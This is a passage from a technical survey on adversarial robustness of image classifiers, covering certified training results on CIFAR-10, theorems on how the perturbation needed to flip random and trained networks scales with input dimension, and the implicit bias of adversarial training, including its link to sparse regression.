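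*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits Yang and colleagues with first noting that the certifiable radius shrinks as dimension grows. It tries to reduce this effect by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does the same, removing input directions that carry little information about the data but that an attacker could exploit. The negative theorems do not rule out such methods, because they use structure that a worst-case original classifier does not provide. However, the dual method's certificates are for l2, so the certified radius still shrinks by a factor of √d when they are converted to l-infinity.

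### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

The leading l-infinity certificates for CIFAR-10 come from networks trained to be easy to certify. Networks from ordinary adversarial training are hard to certify. When De Palma ran a complete verifier on two of them, with up to ten minutes per image, it certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images at a radius of 2/255 and none at 8/255.

Certified training therefore includes in its training objective an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Loose interval bounds work better here than tighter linear relaxations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations: tighter relaxations make the objective less smooth, and training with interval bounds produces weights for which those bounds are nearly exact.

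Training on intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix the two kinds of bound. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · (loss under a PGD attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the PGD loss with a term that makes the network, on attacked images, imitate an adversarially trained teacher's answers on the clean ones. De Palma's CC-Dist imitates the teacher's internal features instead. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, with "attacked" meaning accuracy under AutoAttack:

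| Budget | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | 0 of 10 images |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | 0 of 10 images |

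At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower than that of its teacher, which has the same architecture. SortNet does better with a different architecture. Its layers never increase l-infinity distances, which avoids the growing product of layer norms, and it reaches 40.39% certified accuracy with 54.84% clean accuracy.

Progress for ReLU networks at this budget has nearly stopped. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, training on interval bounds alone certifies 35.28%, about half a point less than AD-CERT. The 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's mean extends half a point on either side. Researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set, according to Kaulen and colleagues, who found a worse trade-off between clean and certified accuracy almost everywhere when they tuned on held-out training images instead. At 2/255 the newer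 methods have a clear advantage over interval training alone, which certifies only 55.99%.

### What the gap reveals

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For AD-CERT at 8/255, it is between 35.84% and 36.69%, a gap of 0.85 points. At 2/255 the gap is 3.31 points. The gap consists of images on which AutoAttack found no error and the verifier found no proof within its 1,000-second limit.

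Part of such a gap can come from the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that, for one MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images and a complete one certified 63.24%. The network was equally robust in both cases, but the complete verifier could prove it for about 12 percentage points more of the images.

For the adversarially trained teacher at 8/255, the two bounds show little more than that its true robust accuracy is at most 41.99%. Its lack of certificates does not show whether it is more or less robust than its student. The narrow gap between the student's bounds is some evidence that AutoAttack's estimate is close to the true robust accuracy where a complete verifier can check it. But the student's training also made it easier to analyse, and an attack might miss more adversarial examples on the teacher.

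The same uncertainty applies to the models with the highest attacked accuracy. The 75.28% that *VanillaBench* lists at 8/255 is an upper bound on robust accuracy and comes without a certificate. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised model, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws at each step. This figure is also an accuracy under attack, and too few draws could make the gradients noisy and weaken the attack. SortNet's certified accuracy is about 35 points below both figures, but SortNet is a different network, so the gap does not measure how far either figure overstates robust accuracy.

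## How small a perturbation flips a random network as the input dimension grows?

Attacks and certificates measure one trained network at a time. To learn how the flipping radius changes with the input dimension d, theorists often study networks with random weights, as most networks have before training. A random network has learned nothing, so a "flip" means only that the sign of its score changes. Because the weights have a known distribution, many of the theorems hold for any fixed input.

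### One random neuron

Take a single neuron with score w·x. Its d weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d, and every input coordinate is +1 or −1. The score is a sum of d terms with variance 1/d, so its variance is one at every d. The average absolute weight is √(2/(πd)), so ‖w‖₁ is close to √(2d/π). The formula for linear classifiers then gives

flipping radius = |w·x| / ‖w‖₁ ≈ |w·x| · √(π/(2d)).

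At the CIFAR-10 dimension of 3,072, ‖w‖₁ is about 44. Half of such neurons have a score between −0.67 and 0.67, so the median flipping radius is about 0.015. The coordinates span a range of 2, so this radius is about 0.8% of the range, or 2/255. A perturbation at the usual limit of 8/255 flips 99.4% of random neurons. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 49 times as many coordinates, so the median radius is seven times smaller, about 0.28/255.

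Rescaling the input to unit length makes each coordinate +1/√d or −1/√d. The score shrinks by a factor of √d, and so does the flipping radius, because the l1 norm of the weights stays the same. The radius is then of order 1/d, with a median of 0.000275 at d = 3,072. The input coordinates also shrink, to a magnitude of 0.018, so the perturbation is still 1.5% of a coordinate.

Multiplying the weights by a constant has no effect on the radius. With constant factors left out, the possibilities are:

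| Input coordinates | Weight variance | Score | l1 norm of w | Flipping radius | Radius ÷ coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1/d | 1 | √d | 1/√d | 1/√d |
| ±1 | 1 | √d | d | 1/√d | 1/√d |
| ±1/√d | 1/d | 1/√d | √d | 1/d | 1/√d |
| ±1/√d | 1 | 1 | d | 1/d | 1/√d |

The same conversion works for a ReLU network without biases, since doubling its input doubles its score. With other activations, the score may not scale in proportion to the input. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give the example of units that compute max(t − 1, 0). If the input is much shorter than √d, no unit reaches the threshold, and a small perturbation leaves the score at zero.

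### Counting paths through a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the single-neuron calculation to deep ReLU networks. They assume He initialisation, the usual starting point for such networks, which gives a unit with k inputs random weights with mean zero and variance 2/k. They also assume that weights in different layers are independent, that weights of the same unit are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU is off half the time, regardless of the weights. The last assumption is an approximation, but a good one before training.

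The derivative of the score with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all the paths from that coordinate to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and zero otherwise. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms between different paths. In each remaining term, a unit with k inputs contributes a factor of 1/k, because its squared weight averages 2/k and its ReLU is on with probability ½.

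The product of these factors along a path is also a probability. Imagine a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one of the k incoming connections at each unit with equal chance. The walk follows a given path with exactly that probability. Since it always ends at some input, the products add up to one over all paths, however many layers there are and however they connect. If the connections treat all input coordinates alike, each coordinate gets a share of 1/d. (The output unit has no ReLU, which changes the total by a constant factor but not its growth with d.)

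The gradient therefore has an l2 norm of order one, coordinates of order 1/√d and an l1 norm of order √d. At first order, an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the score by about ε√d. The gradient of the loss is a weighted combination of the class scores' gradients, and its l1 norm also grows as √d. The symmetry condition holds exactly for fully connected layers, and for convolutional layers it fails only near the edges of the image. The theorem does not cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

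In l2 terms, these networks do not become more sensitive as d grows, because the l2 norm of the gradient stays the same.

The result corrects Goodfellow and colleagues, who predicted growth in proportion to d by assuming a fixed average weight. Initialisation schemes instead shrink the weights as 1/√d to keep signals the same size from layer to layer. Shrinking them as 1/d would stop the l1 norm from growing, but the network would be no more robust because the score would shrink too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that the fading signal would make deep networks impossible to train.

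Average pooling, which replaces a block of k values with their mean, is an exception. Its weights are fixed at 1/k, whereas a random layer's weights have a typical size of 1/√k, so pooling shrinks the gradient more. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that layers averaging over a₁, …, aₙ values divide the gradient by √(a₁⋯aₙ). If average pooling alone reduces each channel to a single pixel, the gradient's l1 norm no longer grows with d.

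In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 trained networks per design, networks with average pooling were more robust than those that shrank the image in other ways, at nearly the same accuracy. The gain was smaller than the theorem suggests, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialisation.

### Enlarging CIFAR-10 images

To test whether the √d growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At the largest size, d is 64 times larger and √d is 8 times larger, but the images contain no new information. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and the spacing of their filters increased with image size so that each filter covered the same part of the picture. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255.

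After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every image size. Adversarial training reduced the growth, and larger perturbation budgets in training reduced it more. The growth nearly disappeared at a budget of about 0.0001 of the pixel range, but accuracy also began to fall there.

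A network could avoid this growth on the enlarged images by averaging each block of copied pixels and then classifying the small image. This would divide each coordinate of the original gradient evenly among the copies, leaving its l1 norm and the flipping radius unchanged. Adversarial training seems to have a similar effect, since the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was about the same at all four image sizes.

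The perturbation per pixel needed to flip Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier stayed the same on enlarged digits, without adversarial training. The convolutional networks probably differ because they start from random weights. Copies of a pixel always have the same value, so ordinary training does little to remove random differences between the weights applied to them. An attacker can exploit those differences by changing the copies separately.

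Gradient norms on the training images fell during training and became independent of d, even without adversarial training, while those on the test images rose and scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation.

Copying pixels raises the input dimension without adding detail, so they repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrinking the images from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability grew with d in much the same way. But adversarially trained networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the large photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the real detail helped them.

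### No flip is much closer than 1/√d

The gradient at x gives only a first-order estimate of the flipping radius, and the true radius could be smaller or larger.

Giacomo De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, rule out a much smaller radius for very wide networks. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the scores at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. The score at x has a standard deviation at least proportional to ‖x‖₂, and the difference between the scores at two inputs has a standard deviation at most proportional to the distance between them. The classification can therefore flip near x only if the score at x is unusually small or changes by an unusually large amount nearby.

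For input coordinates of order one, they prove that flipping the network's output usually requires a perturbation δ with an l1 norm of at least order √d, up to logarithmic factors. Since ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d‖δ‖∞, the l-infinity norm of δ must then be at least of order 1/√d.

The theorem gives the right growth rate but a very loose value. Its conditions also hold for the single random neuron, whose median flipping radius at d = 3,072 is 0.015. With a failure probability of one half, the theorem guarantees that neuron a radius of 0.00007, about 220 times smaller. If the network shrinks the image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 before its final layers, this reduces the guaranteed radius by another factor of four.

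Attacks on random residual networks agree with the predicted scaling. For each input dimension d, De Palma and colleagues attacked 200 such networks at ten random inputs each. From about d = 100 upwards, the median distance to the nearest flip they found scaled as √d in l1, stayed constant in l2 and fell as 1/√d in l-infinity. The theory also suggests that the share of inputs with a flip inside a given distance is proportional to that distance, and random images showed this pattern over most of the range. Halving a small perturbation budget therefore halves the number of inputs that can be flipped, but some can still be flipped at any nonzero budget.

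A perturbation whose direction is chosen without knowledge of the weights has to be much longer than a worst-case one to flip the output. If the network keeps its full resolution until the final layers, such a perturbation has at least a 50% chance of reaching 31% of the input's length without causing a flip. By comparison, the worst-case l2 perturbation for the single neuron at d = 3,072 has a median length of 1.2% of the input's.

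Lipschitz constants give a lower bound on the size of a perturbation that flips the network, without requiring infinite width. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) study the l2 Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. They prove that it is of order √d for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This differs from the order-one gradient norm found by path counting because they give the first-layer weights a variance of 2/N, where N is the number of hidden units, instead of 2/d. They note that their bounds must be multiplied by 1/√d for the usual He initialisation, which makes the constant of order one.

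So the steepest slope is only a constant factor above the typical one. An l2 Lipschitz constant of K implies an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of at most K√d, so the flipping radius is at least |score|/(K√d), with no logarithmic factor. For deeper networks, the upper bound on K includes a factor of (3√2)^L for L hidden layers, which is about 76 at L = 3. The lower bound has no such factor, so the effect of depth is unclear.

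### Why a flip is always nearby

Several papers prove the matching upper bound, that random networks usually have a flip within an l2 distance of order ‖x‖₂/√d. If the input coordinates are of order one, this distance stays constant while the length of the input grows as √d. The proof in Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

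1. The score at x is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x has an l2 norm of at least C.
3. Within an l2 distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

Here a and C do not depend on d. Suppose the score is positive. The gradient norm is at least 2C/3 everywhere within distance 2a/C, so following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and the score becomes negative. For the single neuron, the gradient is constant with a norm of about 1, and the score is below 2 in absolute value 95% of the time. With a = 2 and C = 1, the argument gives a flip within a distance of 4, compared with an input length of 55.

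The hard part is showing that the gradient barely changes near the input. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change by a product of three terms. One depends on the largest coordinate of the gradient and tends to zero as the image grows, roughly because no single coordinate accounts for much of the gradient. The other two terms stay bounded.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, relied on a weaker claim, that the gradient stays large near the input even if it changes direction. A small step from the input switches off only a few of the clearly active ReLUs. If every layer is much narrower than the one before, the units that remain active keep the gradient's norm above a constant. The distance they prove is enough to flip the output has an extra logarithmic factor.

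In 2021, Peter Bartlett and colleagues removed the requirement that layers shrink. According to Montanari and Wu, that result still required the width to be at most exponential in a small power of d, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu showed that they are not, with a proof that sets no upper limit on width and covers most activations in use. The proof achieves this generality because it tracks the score only along the gradient's direction instead of in every direction around x.

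Results for convolutional networks took longer to prove because these networks reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses a geometric argument. Rotating the vector of channel values at every position has the same effect as drawing new first-layer weights, so some rotations of the input give a positive score and others a negative one. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any sizeable set of rotations, so a small rotation can flip the sign. The argument proves that such a perturbation exists but doesn't show how to find it. The dimension in the bound is the number of channels, not the number of pixels. With only a few channels, such as the three in a colour photograph, the bound on the perturbation's size is larger than the norm of the image.

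Daniely and Mehalel count every input coordinate towards the dimension and show that one gradient step of constant length flips the output with probability at least 0.95. Their theorem requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that the result extends to it. Their proof also requires that the number of channels at most double from one layer to the next. Networks for photographs often go from 3 colour channels to 64 in the first layer, and the theorem does not cover those networks.

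Training can also make the gradient vary substantially around an input. In the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on the largest CIFAR-10 images, gradients were on average half as large at the test images as at nearby points.

### Converting l2 results to l-infinity

A lower bound converts without any extra condition, by dividing the l2 distance by √d, as with l2 certificates.

An upper bound is harder to convert to l-infinity, because a perturbation of l2 length r can have an l-infinity norm anywhere from r/√d to r. A flip at l2 distance 1 may change a single coordinate by 1, which is as large as the coordinate itself. The l2 theorems therefore imply a flip at an l-infinity distance of order 1/√d only if the gradient is dense.

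Suppose that a random neuron depends on only 100 of its d inputs, with weights of variance 1/100. Its score still has a variance of one, and its median l2 distance to a flip is still 0.67. But the l1 norm of its weights is about 8 at every d, so its median flipping radius in l-infinity stays at about 0.085 as d grows.

A simple test for density uses the largest coordinate of the gradient g. For any vector,

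‖g‖₁ ≥ ‖g‖₂² / ‖g‖∞.

If the gradient's l2 norm is at least a constant and its largest coordinate is of order √(log d / d), its l1 norm is at least of order √(d / log d). The flipping radius is then at most of order √(log d / d), provided the first-order approximation holds along the sign step.

Montanari and Wu show that the gradient is dense for networks with one hidden layer. It is the sum of a small multiple of x and a Gaussian vector whose coordinates have a typical size of 1/√d. Its l1 norm is therefore about 80% of the largest value possible for its l2 norm, the same as for a linear classifier with a random direction. The path-counting theorem alone shows only that all coordinates have the same average square over many random draws, so the gradient in each draw could still be concentrated on a few coordinates.

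The choice of perturbation affects the logarithmic factor. Montanari and Wu prove that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, so their theorem covers a step in that direction but not a sign step. The gradient's largest coordinate is several times its typical one, so a gradient step has a larger l-infinity norm than necessary. For the single neuron at d = 3,072, the shortest l2 perturbation that flips the score has a median l-infinity norm of about 0.045, three times that of the sign step. Daniely and Mehalel control the gradient in every direction around x, so their argument extends to sign steps if the gradient is dense.

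For random networks with dense gradients, the upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to logarithmic factors. The flipping radius is of order 1/√d if the input coordinates are of order one, and of order 1/d if the input has unit length.

### Attacking only some of the coordinates

A larger random network has both more input coordinates and smaller weights. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They took networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, kept each network fixed, and let PGD change only k of its d input coordinates, chosen at random for each image.

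With an l-infinity budget, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the product ε · k/d. The curves for different values of k nearly coincided when plotted against it. An attacker who controls a tenth of the coordinates therefore needs about ten times the budget of one who controls them all. With an l2 budget, success depended on ε · √(k/d), so the same attacker needs a perturbation about 3.2 times as long.

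A linear classifier gives the same rule. Its score changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the coordinates the attacker can change, and a random subset of k coordinates contains on average a fraction k/d of the sum over all d coordinates. The squared l2 norm of the weights shrinks by the same fraction, which is why the l2 rule has a square root. The agreement is good evidence that the linear approximation also works for trained networks, at least for random subsets.

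The rule worked less well for l1 budgets. The best l1 attack on a linear classifier puts the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest weight, and a small random subset usually doesn't include that coordinate.

These experiments also show that the linear growth predicted by Goodfellow and colleagues holds when the network is fixed. The largest possible change in the output then grows in proportion to the number of coordinates under attack, so attacking four times as many cuts the required budget to a quarter. A new random network with four times as many inputs has weights half as large, so the required budget falls only by half.

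## What does training do to the size of the perturbation needed?

When input coordinates are of order one, a random network's flipping radius shrinks as 1/√d, but training changes the weights and could change this scaling. Ordinary training minimises the loss on unaltered inputs, and many different networks can bring that loss close to zero. These networks differ in robustness, so the flipping radius after training depends on which one gradient descent finds. Researchers call the tendency to find some of these solutions rather than others the implicit bias of training.

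### Ordinary training on nearly orthogonal inputs

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and measure perturbations in l2. The n training inputs have length √d, which corresponds to coordinates of order one. They are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is much smaller than d.

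Their simplest example has d training inputs. Input j has the value √d in coordinate j and zero everywhere else, and half of the inputs belong to each class. Two networks fit these data, each with one hidden unit per training input:

robust network: score = sum over j of yⱼ relu(2xⱼ/√d − 1)

fragile network: score = sum over j of yⱼ relu(xⱼ/√d)

Both give every training input a margin of 1. A unit in the robust network stays off until its coordinate exceeds √d/2, so small changes to the other coordinates do nothing. In the fragile network, the units for the other inputs sit exactly at their thresholds. An attacker can raise all d/2 coordinates of the opposite class slightly, and the effects add up. For d = 3,072:

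| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| l2 flipping radius | 39.2 | 1.41 |
| l-infinity flipping radius | 27.7 | 0.036 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 6,148 | 3,073 |

The last row explains why training favours fragile networks. Once a network classifies every training input correctly, larger weights lower the logistic loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. Earlier theorems cover gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They show that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of this problem:

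minimise the sum of squared weights and biases, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training input.

This maximises the margin for a given size of weights. For a linear classifier without a bias, it also maximises the l2 distance to the decision boundary. With a hidden layer, the two goals can conflict, because the robust network needs biases to keep its units off, and those biases add to the sum of squares without increasing the margin.

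Vardi and colleagues prove that, for every network satisfying these conditions, a single perturbation flips the prediction on any training input when subtracted from a positive input or added to a negative one. This perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, the perturbation's l2 length is at most of order √(d/n). Yet a network with at least n hidden units can fit the same data so that flipping a prediction takes a perturbation of l2 length of order √d.

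The conditions make each unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs and put every training input at a margin of exactly 1. When an attacker moves a positive input against the shared direction, units with positive output weights receive less input or the same amount, and units with negative output weights receive more, because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The units with negative output weights may start below their thresholds, but only slightly. The first part of the move brings them to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the score from 1 to −1 or below. The perturbation can be short because it pushes along n nearly orthogonal directions at once, much as a sign step combines small effects from many coordinates.

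The theorem requires the number of training inputs, n, to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where d is the input dimension and p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. At d = 3,072 this allows 1,024 exactly orthogonal inputs but usually fewer than ten random ones. A corollary allows larger datasets if the inputs with the smallest margin meet the conditions.

In experiments on random inputs with random labels, the shared perturbation also worked when n was as large as d^1.5. It flipped every input whose margin was within 10% of the smallest margin, which included at least 92% of the inputs. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made little difference. But these networks could only memorise their labels, and training continued until the loss fell below 10^−30, far beyond normal practice.

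### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) extends the result to networks that generalise. The data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and examples vary around them with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. With at least k(ln d)² training examples, or about 64 per cluster at d = 3,072, the trained network classifies new examples almost perfectly, yet a single perturbation of l2 length of order √(d/k) flips nearly all of them. A network with one unit per cluster would be just as accurate, but flipping its output would take an l2 perturbation longer than √d/8.

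The source of the fragility is visible in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Its score is of order one, but all k centres contribute to its gradient, which therefore has length of order √(k/d), so a perturbation of length √(d/k) is enough to change the predicted label. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network is also sensitive to all k directions, although it isn't linear. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is much more robust, because changing the prediction then takes a perturbation of order √d.

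These perturbations are about 1/√k of the input's length for any d. With only two clusters, the theorem doesn't give a small perturbation in any dimension. A larger d matters because it allows more clusters that are nearly orthogonal to each other. If the centres are random, k can grow roughly as √d, and the perturbation's length then grows only as d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

### Training that barely moves the weights

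Very wide networks can fit their training data while each unit's weights stay close to their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) considers unit-length inputs and a network with N hidden ReLU units, whose starting weight vectors each have length about √d. The paper defines training as lazy if no unit's weight vector moves by more than C/√N, for some constant C.

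If training moves each unit's weight vector by at most C/√N, where N is the number of units, one gradient step of l2 length of order 1/√d provably flips the prediction with high probability. Each unit has an output weight of ±1/√N, so its movement changes the score by at most C/N, and all N units together change it by at most C. The score therefore stays of order one, while the gradient keeps its starting length of order √d. The result also covers adversarial training, provided that the weights stay within the same limit.

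Up to constants, the theorem requires the width N to lie between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). If the constants are one, no width qualifies until d is about 3 million. At d = 3,072, the input dimension for CIFAR-10, N would have to be at least 234 million and at most 963. The theorem therefore applies to very large d, not to networks for CIFAR-10. In the paper's experiments, accuracy under attack rose when the weights were allowed to move further from their starting values.

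### Converting the theorems to l-infinity

All three results use the l2 norm. In the first two, the robust networks also have an l-infinity radius of at least order one. As with random networks, an l2 perturbation that flips a trained network's output gives a good l-infinity bound only if it is dense. For random inputs or cluster centres, the shared perturbation has roughly Gaussian coordinates, so it is dense up to a logarithmic factor. In lazy training, the weights move too little to make the initially dense gradient sparse.

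With every input rescaled to length √d, and with constants and logarithms left out, the sizes are:

| Setting | l2 length that flips the prediction | l-infinity norm, if dense |
|---|---|---|
| n nearly orthogonal inputs | √(d/n) | 1/√n |
| k nearly orthogonal clusters | √(d/k) | 1/√k |
| Lazy training | 1 | 1/√d |

For structured data, the sum of the labelled inputs can be concentrated on a few coordinates. The l2 theorems then say little about l-infinity.

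### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, adversarial training can use the exact worst-case margin. With the logistic loss, it minimises the average over the training examples of

log(1 + exp(−(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁))).

Ordinary l1-regularised training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) plus λ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training instead puts the l1 norm inside each example's margin, where its effect depends on the slope of the loss. The slope has magnitude 0.5 at a worst-case margin of 0 but only 0.0067 at a margin of 5. An example with a large worst-case margin therefore does little to shrink the weights, whereas the λ‖w‖₁ penalty has the same strength whatever the margins are.

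Whether this matters depends on the largest l-infinity distance that a linear classifier can keep from every training input. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that if the perturbation budget is above this distance, the worst-case loss has a finite minimiser, and some l1 penalty outside the loss gives the same solution. If the budget is below it, the data are robustly separable, and training can push the worst-case loss towards zero by increasing the weights without limit, so the penalty fades.

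In the separable case, gradient descent converges to the direction that solves

maximise over ‖w‖₂ = 1 the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁.

Gradient descent gives rise to the l2 constraint, while the attack adds the l1 term. At ε = 0 the solution is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest l2 distance to the training inputs. As ε approaches the limit of robust separability, the solution approaches the classifier with the largest l-infinity distance. Training against l2 perturbations subtracts ε‖w‖₂ instead, which is constant under the l2 constraint. Li and colleagues show that this training converges to the same direction as ordinary training, but faster.

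*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the l1 term can change the scaling with d. The training set is a single positive input, (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q² coordinates equal to 1/q, so d = q² + 1 and the input's length is √5 for every d. Ordinary training makes the weights proportional to the input. Taking w = x gives a score of 5 and an l1 norm of 2 + q, so the flipping radius is 5/(2 + q), which shrinks as 1/√d. At d = 3,026 it is 0.088. Adversarial training with any budget between 1/q and 2 puts all the weight on the first coordinate, which gives a radius of 2 for every d.

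For a single training input, the limiting weight on each coordinate has a size proportional to |xᵢ| − ε, or zero if that is negative. Adversarial training thus gives no weight to any coordinate that the attacker could erase. The l1 norm also discourages opposite weights on copies of the same pixel, because they cancel in the score but add up in the norm. This fits the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, where adversarial training made vulnerability grow more slowly with d.

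### How quickly training gets there

Li and colleagues' proof for l-infinity requires step sizes that are exponentially small in √d. At d = 3,072, e^(−√d) is about 10^−24. Feng and Paudice prove convergence to the same direction for any constant step size. After t steps, the distance from that direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and in their example with two training inputs, the distance approaches exactly this value. The formula gives about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion, so a practical training run could stop well before reaching the limiting direction.

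Large steps help less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In ordinary logistic regression, a step size proportional to the planned number of steps T can reduce the loss to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice show that adversarial training has no comparable guarantee. For every sufficiently large T, they construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss after T steps is above a fixed constant, whatever the step size.

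That dataset is the single-input example with q = 4T². The l1 term pushes the small weights towards zero, but the steps overshoot, so the weights keep changing sign. Together they make ‖w‖₁ large enough to outweigh the progress on the first coordinate. The example is extreme, since it needs 16 trillion coordinates for T = 1,000. On any fixed robustly separable dataset, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t, although for some datasets it also rises infinitely often.

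### Sparse regression

Lasso regression adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables. The two methods' coefficients followed almost identical paths as λ and the allowed perturbation size varied.

When there are more coefficients than training examples, many coefficient vectors usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for budgets up to a threshold, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm. Above a second threshold, it sets every coefficient to zero. For inputs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with both targets equal to 1, the paper's formulas give thresholds of 0.5 and 1, so training at a budget of 0.5 still fits the unaltered training data exactly. The exact fit with the smallest l2 norm is riskier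 because the bound on its additional error under l-infinity attacks grows as √d.

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, explain when the coefficients become exactly zero. For a linear model, the gradient penalty that approximates adversarial training at small budgets is

ε‖w‖₁ × (average absolute slope of the loss).

Xie and Huo keep d fixed, let the sample size n grow, and shrink the budget as η/√n for some constant η. If a coefficient's true value is zero, the probability that its estimate is exactly zero then stays positive in the limit.

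The absolute value |wⱼ| has a kink at zero, which keeps the estimate at exactly zero unless random variation in the data outweighs the penalty. Both shrink as 1/√n, so the estimate is zero in some samples and not in others. If the perturbation budget shrinks faster than this, the penalty has no effect in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, the bias from the penalty dominates. Training against lp perturbations with 1 < p < ∞ doesn't produce exact zeros in this way, because the corresponding penalty has no kink where a single coefficient crosses zero.

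For independent standard Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian noise, Xie and Huo's limiting distribution implies that each coefficient whose true value is zero has a 57.5% chance of being estimated as exactly zero at η = 1. This probability doesn't depend on the noise level, because the noise level affects the random variation and the average slope equally. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise prove error bounds for budgets chosen without knowing the noise level, whereas the usual theory for Lasso requires knowing it.

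Even so, the method often selects the wrong variables. In one of Xie and Huo's simulations, seven of the ten inputs are irrelevant, and the limiting chance of setting all seven coefficients to zero is about 2%. They fix this by allowing larger perturbations on inputs whose ordinary estimates are close to zero, and the chance of selecting exactly the right variables then tends to one. These limits assume that the perturbation budget shrinks as the dataset grows, so they describe adversarial training as a statistical method and not as a defence with a fixed budget such as 8/255.

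### Feature purification

Unlike a linear classifier, which can only reweight its inputs, a network also learns features in its hidden layer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse how adversarial training changes those features. In their data model, each input is the sum of about s of d perpendicular features, plus noise, where s is below √d and the sum has a length of order one. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features present, with weights of similar size.

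Ideally, each hidden unit would detect one feature and use its threshold to ignore weak signals. Ordinary training comes close to this, but it typically also gives each unit a small amount of every other feature, of order s/d. An ordinary input contains only about s features, so it barely overlaps with this "dense mixture". But an attacker can add a little of every feature at once, and the small effects accumulate across the network.

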